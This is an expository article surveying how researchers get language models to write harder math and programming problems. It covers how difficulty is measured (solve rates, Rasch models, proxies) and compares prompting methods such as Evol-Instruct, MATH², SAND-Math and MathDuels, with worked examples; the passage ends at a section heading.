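# Making language models write harder problems: methods for raising the difficulty of generated questions, and what that difficulty consists of

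## What makes a generated problem hard, and how is that measured?

Researchers use large language models to write mathematics and programming problems, both to test other models and to train them, and much recent work tries to make those problems harder. The author is the model that writes a problem, and a solver is a model that attempts it. The verifier, which may be a model, an ordinary program or a person, decides whether the problem is valid (complete, free of contradiction, with a determinate answer) and which answer is right. Solvers are graded against the gold answer, which the author usually supplies with the problem. A single model can take more than one role. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had each of 19 models write problems and attempt those of all the others.

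The demand for harder problems comes partly from testing. Developers compare models on benchmarks, mostly fixed sets of questions, which stop being useful once the best models all score near the top. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed. By their measure, 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks were saturated, and keeping the test questions private did little to prevent it. People can write harder replacements, but *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) points out that the time and money needed to build and check new tasks make it difficult to keep pace with the models. This difficulty has led to interest in having models write the problems.

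Training is another motive. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning, the model attempts a problem, a checker marks the attempt, and the procedure makes successful attempts more likely. In a common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at one problem and the procedure scores each attempt against the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every attempt equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to learning, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, a group of n attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. For eight attempts and any p between 0.2 and 0.8, this probability is at least 83.2%, and *DRIFT* (2026) uses this figure to justify its band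 of medium difficulty. At p = 0.99, the probability is under 8%.

A useful training problem is one that the solver often fails but sometimes solves. A strong model learns little from problems it nearly always solves, and these make up more of a training set as the model improves. Problems can also be too hard to learn from. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems with a success rate so close to zero that no practical number of attempts yields a signal.

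A problem's difficulty depends on who is solving it, so a claim that an author writes hard problems is incomplete unless it names the solvers. LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, labels each exercise Easy, Medium or Hard. *PerfArena* (2026) ran 13 models on 33 exercises at each level. The site accepted 100% of GPT-6 Astra's solutions to the Easy exercises and 99% of its solutions to the Hard ones. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 99% and 73%. The Hard exercises were therefore much harder than the Easy ones for GPT-5.4 mini, but barely harder for GPT-6 Astra. Models and humans also differ in which problems they find hard. In *RIDE* (2025), difficulty estimated from 35 models' answers to 2,000 mathematics questions had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

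### Four reasons why a solver fails

A wrong answer alone does not show why a solver failed. For example, nearly any solver can work out that it takes 32 dominoes, each covering two squares, to cover an 8-by-8 board. There are at least four quite different ways to make solvers fail on this problem.

One kind of difficulty is depth, the need to find an idea or structure that the problem statement does not give. An example is finding the greatest number of dominoes that fit on an 8×8 board with two diagonally opposite corners removed. The answer is 30, not the 31 that comes from halving the 62 remaining squares. If the board is coloured like a chessboard, the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 30 squares of that colour and 32 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so at most 30 fit, and it is easy to place 30. The statement doesn't mention colours, so the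 solver has to think of colouring the board.

Asking for the total number of dominoes that would cover forty boards, with a list of dimensions such as 346 by 218, adds only labour. The method is the same, but the solver has forty multiplications to do and forty chances to make a mistake. Asking how many dominoes cover a Canadian draughts board adds obscurity, because only a solver who happens to know that the board has twelve rows of twelve squares will reach the answer, 72. Convoluted wording and requirements hidden in a subordinate clause also produce obscurity. The question becomes defective if it leaves out the size of the board, or if the gold answer to the original version is recorded as 64, so that each solver who correctly replies 32 counts as a failure. A defective problem can look harder than any of the others, because no amount of ability helps.

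A problem can be hard for several of the four reasons at once, and which ones apply depends on the solver. The missing-corners puzzle is old, and a model that saw it in training can recall the colouring argument, so the puzzle has little depth for that model.

### Solve rate and the Rasch model

The basic measure of difficulty is the solve rate, the share of attempts at a problem that are correct. When measured over one attempt per problem, it is also called pass@1. Measuring it requires a gold answer and, for a single problem, a fair number of attempts. A solver that succeeds one time in five will fail four times in a row with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, so a short run of failures is weak evidence that the problem is beyond it. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) therefore tests each model on each problem repeatedly, and treats the problems with a pass probability near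 50% as the model's boundary.

A solve rate of 40% among weak solvers does not mean the same as 40% among strong ones. To put both on one scale, researchers borrow a model from educational testing that Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each solver an ability s and each problem a difficulty d, and sets

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − d))).

The solver's chance of success depends only on the gap between s and d, and it is 50% when ability equals difficulty. The gap is measured in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds. A solver succeeds 73% of the time when one logit above the problem and 27% when one logit below it. Xu and colleagues convert logits to Elo points, the units of chess ratings, by multiplying by 400/ln 10, or about 174. An advantage of 400 Elo points is then 2.3 logits, which means odds of ten to one and a success rate of 91%. Because a solver can guess on multiple-choice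 questions, *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) adds a guessing probability c as a floor and lets the Rasch curve cover only the remaining 1 − c. With four options and c = 0.25, equal ability and difficulty give a success rate of 62.5% instead of 50%.

Fitting the model means choosing all the abilities and difficulties together to make the observed successes and failures as probable as possible. If nobody solves a problem, its estimated difficulty rises without limit, because a larger d makes every failure more probable, whatever the solver's ability. (If everybody solves it, the estimate falls without limit.) The usual remedy is regularisation. Xu and colleagues subtract a penalty λd² for each problem, which pulls extreme values toward zero. The estimate is then finite, but its size depends on the penalty. If eighteen solvers of ability 0 all fail, the estimated difficulty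 is about 3.3 logits with λ = 0.1 and about 5.2 with λ = 0.01. The failures establish only that the problem's difficulty is somewhere above the ability of those eighteen solvers, if the problem has a correct answer at all.

When every solver attempts every problem, Rasch difficulty ranks the problems in the same order as solve rate and adds no information about why solvers fail. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) looked for reasons in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, using the records of 5,000 models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems. They estimated a Rasch difficulty for each problem, showed batches of easy and hard problems to Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked it to propose explanations, and tested these on held-back problems. Problems that need multistep bookkeeping, in which one result feeds the next calculation, were about 1.5 logits harder than the rest. Problems with a faulty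 reference answer made up 1% of the set and were about 3.7 logits harder, so when generated problems are sorted by difficulty, broken ones are likely to appear near the top.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether their explanations of difficulty were causal. They had a model edit questions to change one property at a time, such as by adding a fourth kind of clothing to a shopping problem that had three. Edits intended to raise difficulty cut average accuracy on GSM8K from 45% to 30%. A fourth item only adds more work, so extra work alone does make some solvers fail. But the solvers in that test were small, with fewer than 30 billion parameters. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 kept near-perfect accuracy on simple tasks as the instances grew, and its reasoning grew proportionally longer. Extra steps may lead a weak solver to wrong answers but only slow down a strong one, at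 least until the instance becomes very large.

The Rasch model also assumes that all solvers share one order of difficulty, so a more able solver must have a better chance than a less able one on every problem. This is often false. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) contains 15 types of puzzle in English and Korean, with programs that generate each puzzle and prove that its solution is unique. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% overall and Gemini 3.1 scored 73.6%, but on puzzles that ask for the Korean word for a particular relative, Gemini scored 69.0% and GPT-5.5 only 45.7%. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) handles such cases by giving each model and each question a position in a space, so that the distance between them also affects the chance of success.

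Violations of the shared order can help identify faulty questions. Where the Rasch model holds, success on one question should correlate positively with success on any other, and *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses departures from this pattern to flag questions that are probably invalid. A question that good solvers miss and poor solvers get right may well have a wrong gold answer. But the order also reverses on the kinship puzzles, whose answers are correct. These puzzles partly test vocabulary that one model knows better than the other, so a reversed order can indicate obscure vocabulary as well as a defect.

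### Size, length and labels as substitutes

Measuring solve rates takes many attempts by many solvers. The easiest substitutes to compute are features of the problem or its written solution. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these with Rasch difficulties estimated from more than 4,000 models per dataset. Answer length did best, with a rank correlation of 0.56 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but its correlation was −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The number of reasoning steps correlated at 0.49 on GSM8K and −0.08 on MATH. Because these correlations change sign between datasets, the measures are of little use for checking whether an author has made a problem harder.

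Harder puzzles are not always larger, as Choi and colleagues show. Most puzzle generators have a setting for size, such as the dimensions of a grid, and their makers call the large puzzles hard. Choi and colleagues instead set difficulty by the success rate of a reference solver, Gemini 3 Flash. They adjusted each generator until the solver got about 75% of the Easy puzzles right, 50% of the Medium and 25% of the Hard, within ten percentage points and measured on 100 puzzles at each level. They then compared the sizes of the puzzles. From Easy to Hard, the most salient measure of size grew in 8 of the 15 puzzle types, stayed fixed or changed irregularly in 5, and shrank in 2.

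| Puzzle | Size, from Easy to Hard | What else changes | Reference solver's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship (name a relative) | Chain of 4–5 relations shrinks to 2–3 | Irrelevant remarks rise from 15 to 112; finer distinctions between Korean terms | 77% to 31% |
| Cipher, in English (decode a text) | Text of 20–24 letters shrinks to 6–10 | A second layer of encryption | Falls by 52 points |
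| Saju (traditional calendar) | Same length | More conversions without intermediate guidance | 79% to 23% |
| Time (work out a date) | Same length | Heavier use of a traditional 60-day cycle | 77% to 19% |

The count of 7 in 15 depends on which settings the designers chose to vary, so it doesn't estimate how often size is a poor guide to difficulty in general. But a shorter problem can clearly be harder. The order of the levels also held for other solvers, with accuracy falling from Easy to Hard in 255 of 300 combinations of model and task. The Hard puzzles all have roughly the same solve rate, but for different reasons. Burying a kinship chain under 112 irrelevant remarks makes the problem obscure, while a second layer of encryption mostly adds labour. In Sudoku, the grid stays at 9 by 9 and the number of given digits drops from 41 to 33, so the solver has to find longer or less obvious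 deductions, which could be classed as either labour or depth.

Another family of substitutes is based on the solver's reasoning instead of the problem. Current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and harder problems would seem to need more of them. In *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum*, Jung and Jung (2025) propose to define difficulty as the number of steps in a capable model's written reasoning. They object, with some justification, that the length of a text measures verbosity and that scores from a model acting as judge drift with the prompt. However, theirs is a position paper without experiments. In response to the concern that models write needlessly long chains on simple tasks, they say that a proper chain contains only the necessary steps, but whether this is true of real chains has to be tested.

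*Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) tests whether longer reasoning indicates a harder problem. It uses mazes, because the number of operations a standard search algorithm needs to solve one is an exact measure of its complexity. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with the algorithm's full record of its search. On new mazes of the same kind, the length of the model's reasoning roughly followed the true complexity, but on mazes built by a different method the relation disappeared. Given empty grids without walls, the easiest case possible, the model found a valid path in only 5 of 100, and in some cases it ran on to its limit of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Length followed the unfamiliarity of the maze more than its complexity. Such a small, specialised model is a poor stand-in for a commercial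 one, but the result undercuts the assumption that a long chain of reasoning must mean a hard problem.

A more careful version measures the shortest reasoning that suffices. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut a model's reasoning after every step, made it answer immediately, and recorded the first point at which it was right. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the model Qwen3 wrote 372.5 steps on average when 29.9 were enough by this measure. Stopping at the first correct point would also have raised its accuracy from 58.3% to 91.7%, because it often abandoned a right answer later. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the method probes the model hundreds of times and accepts the first right answer, even if the model gives it only once. The measure also requires the gold answer and applies only to the model tested. It is undefined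 when that model never gets the problem right, which is the most important case for an author trying to write problems that defeat strong solvers. Measuring disagreement among a solver's repeated answers at least requires no gold answer.

The last and simplest substitute is to ask a model whether the problem is hard. Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, tried this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 1,825 LeetCode problems. Its label matched the site's 37.75% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the three labels. Of the 385 problems that the site calls Hard, it labelled 321 Easy, 43 Medium and 21 Hard. Tabib and Deedar then gave GPT-4o the titles of 21 Hard problems and asked it to write new Hard problems with the same algorithmic core, large inputs, tight limits and a sketch of the solution. It wrote 385 problems. They removed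 any remarks about difficulty and asked GPT-4o to classify the problems. It labelled 384 of them Medium and one Hard.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from this striking inconsistency. First, GPT-4o judged descriptions from which the researchers had removed or paraphrased the numerical limits, and in programming those limits often determine whether a naive method is fast enough. If they treated the new problems the same way, as the shared protocol implies, they removed part of what was supposed to make them hard. A conventional classifier reached 86% on the real problems, but it had the limits and each problem's acceptance rate, which is a kind of solve rate among human users. Second, and more seriously here, the researchers compared one label with another and had no solve rates for the 385 new problems. We therefore can't tell whether the problems were easy, which would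 make the second label closer to the truth than the first, or hard, which would make the second label wrong.

Other, later models make different errors. In *QuantumBench* (2025), GPT-5-chat rated physics questions as harder than human experts did, and Ding and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's rankings of pairs of problems agreed with people less well than rankings computed from solvers' results. Lugoloobi and Russell offer a possible explanation in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025). They trained linear readouts on the activations of 60 models and could recover human difficulty ratings of competition mathematics problems with a correlation of about 0.88, but difficulty measured by models' own failures was much harder to recover. A model told to write a hard problem may therefore be working from a fairly good idea of what people find hard, but a much poorer idea of which problems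 another model will fail to solve.

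## Which instructions get a model to write a harder problem?

A prompt that only asks for a hard problem doesn't specify what should make it hard. When Shah, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions*, gave leading models of the time a list of skills and asked for difficult questions, the models often made the questions difficult by requiring tedious calculation. Most methods therefore give the model a more specific instruction, such as to add a condition, merge two topics, bring in a theorem, or write about a topic on which the solver is known to fail.

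### Rewriting a seed problem

Several later rewriting prompts are based on Evol-Instruct, the method that *WizardLM* (2023) introduced. It was meant to produce training data for chatbots, so the seeds were instructions of every kind, and only a small part were mathematical. In each round, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrites every instruction using one of six prompts, drawn at random. With one prompt, the model writes a new instruction on a rarer subject. With the other five, called the "in-depth" operations, it adds a constraint, deepens the question, replaces general terms with specific ones, requires more steps of reasoning, or complicates the input by attaching something like a block of data or code.

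The in-depth prompts ask for a version that is "a bit harder" for systems such as ChatGPT but that people can still understand and answer. The researchers limited each rewrite to 10 to 20 extra words because they feared that a training set full of extremely complex instructions would make the model generalise worse. They intended difficulty to build up over four rounds, which turned 52,000 seeds into 250,000 instructions.

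The pipeline discards a rewrite if ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing to the original, if the answer to it contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, if the answer consists only of punctuation and words like "the" and "of", or if the rewrite copies a phrase such as "rewritten prompt" from the rewriting instructions. The original then returns to the pool to be rewritten again in the next round.

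The "sorry" rule is counterproductive for anyone who wants problems that strong models can't solve. The same model writes the instructions and answers them, so the rule removes instructions that the model declines as beyond its ability. Instructions that the model answers confidently but wrongly stay in, because none of the rules checks whether an answer is correct.

The evidence for Evol-Instruct was indirect. The researchers trained a small model on 70,000 of its instructions and had people compare the model's answers with ChatGPT's. Across the whole test set, people preferred ChatGPT by 40.8% of comparisons to 28.0%, but on the hardest instructions they preferred the trained model by 42.9% to 35.0%. These 2023 figures suggest that complex instructions were useful for training, but they don't measure how much harder the rewrites were than the seeds. The instructions were open-ended and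 had no gold answers, so their difficulty couldn't be measured by solve rate either.

The five operations also reflect one team's idea of complexity, and they don't suit every subject. Demanding a faster algorithm makes a programming task harder but makes no sense in a chat. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) therefore let the model devise the operations in Auto Evol-Instruct, the method introduced in *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*. Their starting prompt tells the model to list as many ways as it can to make the instruction more complex, plan a combination of them, carry out the plan within the same limit of 10 to 20 added words, and then repair anything unreasonable in the result. MathDuels later made a similar process, meta-prompting, a separate stage.

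A second model revises the starting prompt after failures. It reads the successive versions of a batch of instructions and looks for faults, such as a rewrite that is no more complex than the original. It then edits the prompt, for example by adding a line which says that complexity must increase. The second model does this several times in parallel, and the pipeline tries each edited prompt on a separate set of instructions and keeps the one with the lowest failure rate,

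λ = failed rewrites / instructions tried.

The cycle repeats until λ stops falling or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

Here too, fixed rules detect failure from the author model's answer to the rewritten instruction. For example, a rewrite counts as failed if the answer contains "understood" or "thank you" and ends with a question mark, because the model is chatting about the instruction instead of carrying it out. A low λ therefore means that the rewrites work as instructions, but only the second model judges whether they are hard.

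Revising a deliberately crude starting prompt raised the GSM8K accuracy of a model trained on the rewritten problems from 59.4% to 62.7%. Revising the four-step prompt raised it from 62.7% to 64.4%. The unrevised four-step prompt therefore did as well as the revised crude one, and much of the benefit seems to come from having the model writing the problems list its options before it chooses.

Some instructions also ask for harder language. *AgenticMath* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asks GPT-4o mini for six versions of each seed problem that keep the mathematical intent but have greater difficulty, a richer vocabulary and more varied syntax. If the mathematics stays the same, much of the added difficulty has to come from obscure wording. A review step works against this by scoring each version for clarity, logic and solvability. It allows up to three rounds of revision and drops any version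 that does not score above 4.5 out of 5.

### Smaller models as rewriters

In *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers*, Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested the natural assumption that the strongest model available should rewrite the instructions. They compared pairs of models from two families, including the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Both models in a pair rewrote the same seeds with Evol-Instruct prompts in the same order. A third model answered all the rewritten instructions, so that only the questions differed. The researchers then trained six small models on each of the two sets.

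In Hui and colleagues' tests, four of the six trained models scored higher on GSM8K, and five scored higher on MATH, when the small Llama rather than the large model had written the instructions. The margins were mostly modest. One trained model, for example, scored 67.1% on GSM8K with the small model's instructions and 64.2% with the large model's. Hui and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-72B rate the difficulty of the rewritten instructions. The original GSM8K problems had an average rating of 34. After three rounds of rewriting, the average was 54 with the large model and 72 with the small one.

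Neither measure is a solve rate, and the ratings may partly reflect confusion. By the third round, the rating model classed nearly 70% of the small model's general instructions as "very hard". Hui and colleagues describe these instructions as overly complex and difficult to understand. A model trained on the third-round instructions followed instructions less well than one trained on the second round (33.1% against 36.8% on the strictest count), although its performance in mathematics still improved. The small model may therefore have added obscurity or defects along with useful difficulty.

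Their explanation for the small model's advantage is that the large one follows instructions too well. It puts more probability on its most likely next word, so its rewrites vary less. When rewriting a request for three tips on staying healthy, the large model added only that the tips should be feasible, whereas the small one specified a person who had no time to exercise and could not restrict their diet. The explanation seems plausible, since the Evol-Instruct prompt asks for something only a bit harder. A prompt that asked for a large jump in difficulty might well favour the larger model.

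### Combining two skills

Rewriting usually keeps the subject of the seed. Shah and colleagues instead forced two subjects together, and built a test called MATH² from the results. A strong model first labelled the problems in MATH with the skills they require, such as "ratio and proportion" or "prime number theory", which gave 114 skills. The pipeline then draws a random pair, with one skill from the algebra and prealgebra parts of MATH and the other from a different part, and works through five steps:

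1. The author checks that the two skills aren't too similar.
2. It writes a question that needs both, after reading two sample conversations in which a person criticises such questions and a model improves them.
3. It attempts the question in what the researchers call a "defeatist" way, looking for missing information, contradictions and excessive computation. It does not see the names of the skills at this point.
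4. It judges the question against seven criteria, with a majority vote over four judgements.
5. It solves the question four more times, and the pipeline discards the question if all four answers differ.

Graduate students in computer science checked the remaining questions and solutions. The most common fault was that a question barely required one of its two skills. For instance, a question meant to combine geometry with ratios asked for the side of a square garden crossed by two paths, which required no ratios. The students edited 130 of the final 210 question-solution pairs, changing 59 questions and 97 solutions.

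Some of these edits supplied the difficulty. GPT-4 had written a question about the sequence with a₁ = 1 and aₙ₊₁ = 2aₙ + n, asking for the product of the first five terms, which takes only routine arithmetic. A student changed the rule to a₁ = 2 and aₙ = aₙ₋₁ + 2ⁿ⁻¹ + n, and asked for log₂ a₅₀₀, rounded down. Calculating 500 terms by hand is impractical, but summing the increments gives aₙ = 2ⁿ + n(n+1)/2 − 1. When n = 500, the terms after 2ⁿ are too small to affect the rounded logarithm, so the answer is 500. The need to find this formula came from the student, so we can't credit the difficulty of MATH² to the instruction alone.

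All 25 models that Shah and colleagues tested scored lower on MATH² than on MATH. Each model's MATH² score was also close to the square of its MATH score, as these results for models from 2024 and early 2025 show.

| Model | Score on MATH | Its square | Score on MATH² |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 85.5% | 73.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 60.1% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 72.7% | 52.9% | 63.4% |
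| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.9% | 48.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.7% | 5.1% | 5.2% |

Shah and colleagues explain the result by supposing that a model applies skill i correctly with probability sᵢ. Its score X on MATH is then roughly the average of the sᵢ. The model correctly answers a question that needs skills i and j with probability sᵢsⱼ, and if the pairs are random and independent, the average of sᵢsⱼ is X². They infer that the questions require two distinct skills.

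Squaring each model's original score describes the new scores better than assuming a uniform increase in difficulty. On the Rasch scale, GPT-4o's fall from 77.5% to 60.3% is a shift of 0.82 logits. The same shift would take Llama-3-8B from 22.7% to 11.4%, but it scored 5.2%, almost exactly the square of 22.7%.

The inference that the questions require two distinct skills is weaker, because other kinds of question would also give X². If a MATH problem takes n steps and a model gets each step right with probability q, then X = qⁿ. A problem with twice as many steps has a solve rate of q²ⁿ, which is X², even if every step uses the same skill. Asking for the sum of the answers to two unrelated MATH problems would also give X². If combining the skills required a further idea, which a solver found with probability c, scores should fall to cX², but on the whole they don't fall below X². The relation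 fits questions that simply take twice as much work at least as well as it fits questions with a new kind of difficulty, though the students' selection and editing of questions also affected the scores.

The largest exception is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes long chains of reasoning before it answers and scored 10.5 points above the square. The standard error of a score on 210 questions is about 3 points, so this gap is unlikely to be chance, though o1-preview's 3-point excess could be. Shah and colleagues credit the reinforcement learning behind such models. But a model that rechecks its work should also lose fewer points than others when a problem has more steps, so labour would explain the exception too.

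### Adding theorems and concepts

*SAND-Math* (Manem, Brahma and colleagues, 2025) gives the model material that the seed problem lacks. Its "difficulty hiking" prompt supplies the seed problem, a theorem from the same branch of mathematics and a concept from any branch, picked at random. The model, DeepSeek-R1, must write a new problem at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad whose solution depends on both the theorem and the concept. The new problem must disguise the theorem and never name it, require two or three intermediate steps that aren't obvious, use parameters instead of numbers where that suits it, and have a single whole-number answer. In practice, the model often made only one change: it brought in the theorem, brought in the concept, generalised the problem or added constraints. CoDiQ, another pipeline, has six strategies of this kind.

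One example starts from this problem: for an odd prime p, how many subsets of the numbers from 1 to p − 1 have both a sum and a product divisible by p? The answer is none, because a product of positive numbers smaller than a prime p is never divisible by p. A rating model scored the problem 1 out of 10 for difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 was then given Euler's totient theorem and the concept of a cyclic group, and wrote a new problem: among the numbers from 1 to 8 that share no factor with 9 (1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8), how many subsets have a sum divisible by 9 and a product that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 9? The rating rose to 6.

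Manem and colleagues call the cyclic group essential to the solution, since it turns the condition on products into one on sums. But six numbers have only 64 subsets, so a solver can check them all. The answer is 2, counting {2, 4, 5, 7}, with sum 18 and product 280, and the empty set, whose product is 1 by convention. A solver who overlooks the empty set will answer 1. The original problem had one small idea, which the new version replaces with a short search and an easily missed convention. An author that starts from the statement can easily lose control of what the solution requires, which is one reason other methods change the solution first.

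The effect of hiking was measured largely with the same ratings. Over a sample of problems, the average rating rose from 5.02 to 5.98, and the share rated 6 or higher rose from 47.2% to 76.8%. Manem and colleagues also trained a model on 1,500 problems, in either their original or hiked versions, together with 817 others. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 was 46.4% with the originals and 49.2% with the hiked versions, a gain of a little less than one problem out of 30. The pipeline does use a solver earlier, when it keeps only the 9,211 of 16,281 problems that Qwen2.5-32B answers wrongly. Comparing solve rates before and after hiking would have tested the instruction more directly than either the ratings or the training.

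### Aiming at known weaknesses

None of these instructions is based on where a particular solver fails. In *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026) first looked for where Llama-3.3-70B fails. They had it attempt each MATH problem five times and kept the problems it got wrong every time. Another model then proposed hypotheses about the topics that caused the failures. A typical hypothesis is that the solver is likely to fail on "modular arithmetic, divisibility, and integer properties". The accuracy of a hypothesis is the share of problems on which it correctly predicts whether the solver was right.

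Llama then wrote new problems from prompts that each contained one hypothesis. The researchers filtered out faulty problems, obtained gold answers from three stronger models, and checked those answers by hand. Finally, Llama attempted 20 of the problems for each of ten hypotheses.

The model solved 77% of the original MATH problems but only 45% of the problems about modular arithmetic. A set no harder than MATH would give a score that low only about once in 500 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even though this was the lowest of ten sets. Naming a weakness made the problems harder in only four of the ten sets. The other three scored 55%, 60% and 70%, while the remaining six scored 90% or 95%. The average over all ten sets was 78.5%, slightly higher than on MATH.

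Fu and colleagues conclude that more accurate hypotheses lead to harder problems, but their results show this consistently only for hypotheses drawn from the same list of topics. They used five lists, from very broad to very specific, and tested two hypotheses from each. Within every list, the more accurate hypothesis gave the lower solve rate. Across lists, the hypothesis about modular arithmetic and another about evaluating and composing functions both had an accuracy of 0.82, but their solve rates were 45% and 90%.

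The sample problems suggest why. For a supposed weakness in "calculation and conversion skills", Llama wrote questions such as how many pieces of candy each of 8 friends gets when they share 48 equally, and it solved 90% of that set. For modular arithmetic, it asked for the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 25, which is easy only after noticing that 7² is one less than 50, so 7⁴ leaves remainder 1. The hypothesis specifies a topic but not how to make a problem on it hard. Unlike number theory, everyday arithmetic offers few short problems that require an insight.

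Defects may also account for part of the drop. Fu and colleagues noticed that Llama wrote more faulty problems when it worked from the more accurate hypotheses, which is to be expected because it was writing about its own weakest topics. Some faults remain in the samples, including a geometry and algebra problem that requires the solver to substitute "the value of k" from a "Problem 7" that it does not include. Fu and colleagues also observed that more capable models wrote substantially harder problems from these prompts, which seems to conflict with the advantage of small models in Hui and colleagues' experiments. However, the tasks differed, since Hui's models rewrote seeds and Fu's wrote new problems.

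### One easy problem, four instructions

The effect of the instructions is easier to compare on a single seed. Suppose that a pen costs 3 dollars and a notebook 5 dollars, and the question is what four pens and two notebooks cost. The answer is 22 dollars. An author could follow four of the instructions like this:

| Instruction | Rewritten problem | Answer | Main reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
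| Add a constraint | The same purchase, but every third pen is half price and totals over 20 dollars get 10% off | 18.45 dollars | Labour |
| Combine two skills | Someone buys at least one of each and spends a prime number of dollars below 20. How many totals are possible? | 4 | Labour |
| Add a concept from another branch | The same purchase, but a pen costs as many dollars as an equilateral triangle has rotational symmetries, and a notebook as many as there are Platonic solids | 22 dollars | Obscurity |
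| Generalise | What is the largest whole number of dollars that nobody can spend exactly on pens and notebooks? | 7 | Depth |

Each added constraint can interact with the others and make the problem defective. If the discount started at totals over 21 dollars instead of 20, the first rewrite would no longer have a single answer. The goods cost 22 dollars at full price and 20.50 after the half-price pen, and the problem doesn't specify which total must exceed 21, so a solver could defend either 20.50 or 18.45 dollars.

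In the second rewrite, the solver lists the possible totals and then picks out the primes, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Both tasks are easy and neither helps with the other, so scores should fall to about the square of their original value. The third rewrite follows its instruction only superficially. A better author would make the solution depend on the geometry, but the SAND-Math examples suggest that this is difficult even for a strong model. The table has no row for aiming at a weakness because the effect depends on the solver. For a solver that makes mistakes with percentages, the first rewrite already targets that weakness.

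Only the last rewrite takes an idea to solve. A pen and a notebook cost 8, three pens cost 9, and two notebooks cost 10. Adding pens to these purchases gives every larger amount, and 7 is impossible, so the answer is 7. But for any two prices a and b with no common factor, the answer is ab − a − b, so this puzzle, like the missing-corners one, has little depth for a solver that has memorized the formula.

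Generalising can also go wrong. In another of Manem and colleagues' examples, the seed problem is to find the number of red and blue balls in a bag, given only the chances of drawing certain colours with replacement. The seed is defective because these chances fix the proportion of red balls but not the total. DeepSeek-R1 turned it into the problem of finding the smallest n such that, however the whole numbers from 1 to n are coloured red or blue, four evenly spaced numbers share a colour. The answer is 35, a published constant known as a van der Waerden number. The new problem is valid and much harder, but a solver will probably either recall the constant or need a long computer search.

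## What do meta-prompting and a round of amplification add?

Most of the prompts described so far name a way to make a problem harder, such as adding a constraint or bringing in a theorem. In MathDuels, where Xu and colleagues had models write problems for one another, the author has to find a way for itself. It writes each problem in three stages:

1. In meta-prompting, the author receives a field of mathematics and writes the prompt from which it will write the problem.
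2. In problem generation, it follows this prompt and writes a problem with an answer.
3. In amplification, it rewrites the problem once to make it harder.

An author working on discrete mathematics might, for example, write itself a prompt for a short counting problem with an unusual restriction, then ask how many subsets of the numbers from 1 to 10 contain no two consecutive numbers. The answer is 144, a Fibonacci number, and the method is standard. During amplification, an instruction to make the problem harder would allow either of the following changes. The author could raise the upper limit from 10 to 40, which changes the answer to 267,914,296 but adds only labour, because the method stays the same. It could instead forbid numbers that differ by 2 and allow consecutive ones. The solver then has to notice that the odd and even numbers no longer affect each other, so the problem splits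 into two smaller copies of the original, with five numbers each, and the answer is 13 × 13 = 169.

The researchers' prompts specify the field and the aim of defeating other models, but no theorems, techniques or seed problems. Xu and colleagues call this a "low-prior" process, and it suits a benchmark that ranks models as authors. If the researchers told every model to combine two theorems, they would supply part of the difficulty themselves, as the students who edited MATH² did, and the problems would probably resemble one another. The drawback is that the difficulty depends on each model's own idea of what is hard, and models seem to know more about what people find hard than about what other models find hard.

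*Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (2026) also tries to improve the problem-writing prompt, but it judges the prompt by whether a particular solver fails. Its criterion begins "Judge mathematical difficulty, not verbosity" and requires the solver to get the wrong answer. Three of the four versions also specify how to add difficulty: by changing numbers or relationships, by nesting algebraic expressions, or by chaining dependent calculations. The nesting and chaining versions explicitly call for more steps. A prompt tuned this way targets a real weakness of the solver, but that weakness may only be a tendency to make mistakes in long calculations.

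### How the duel works

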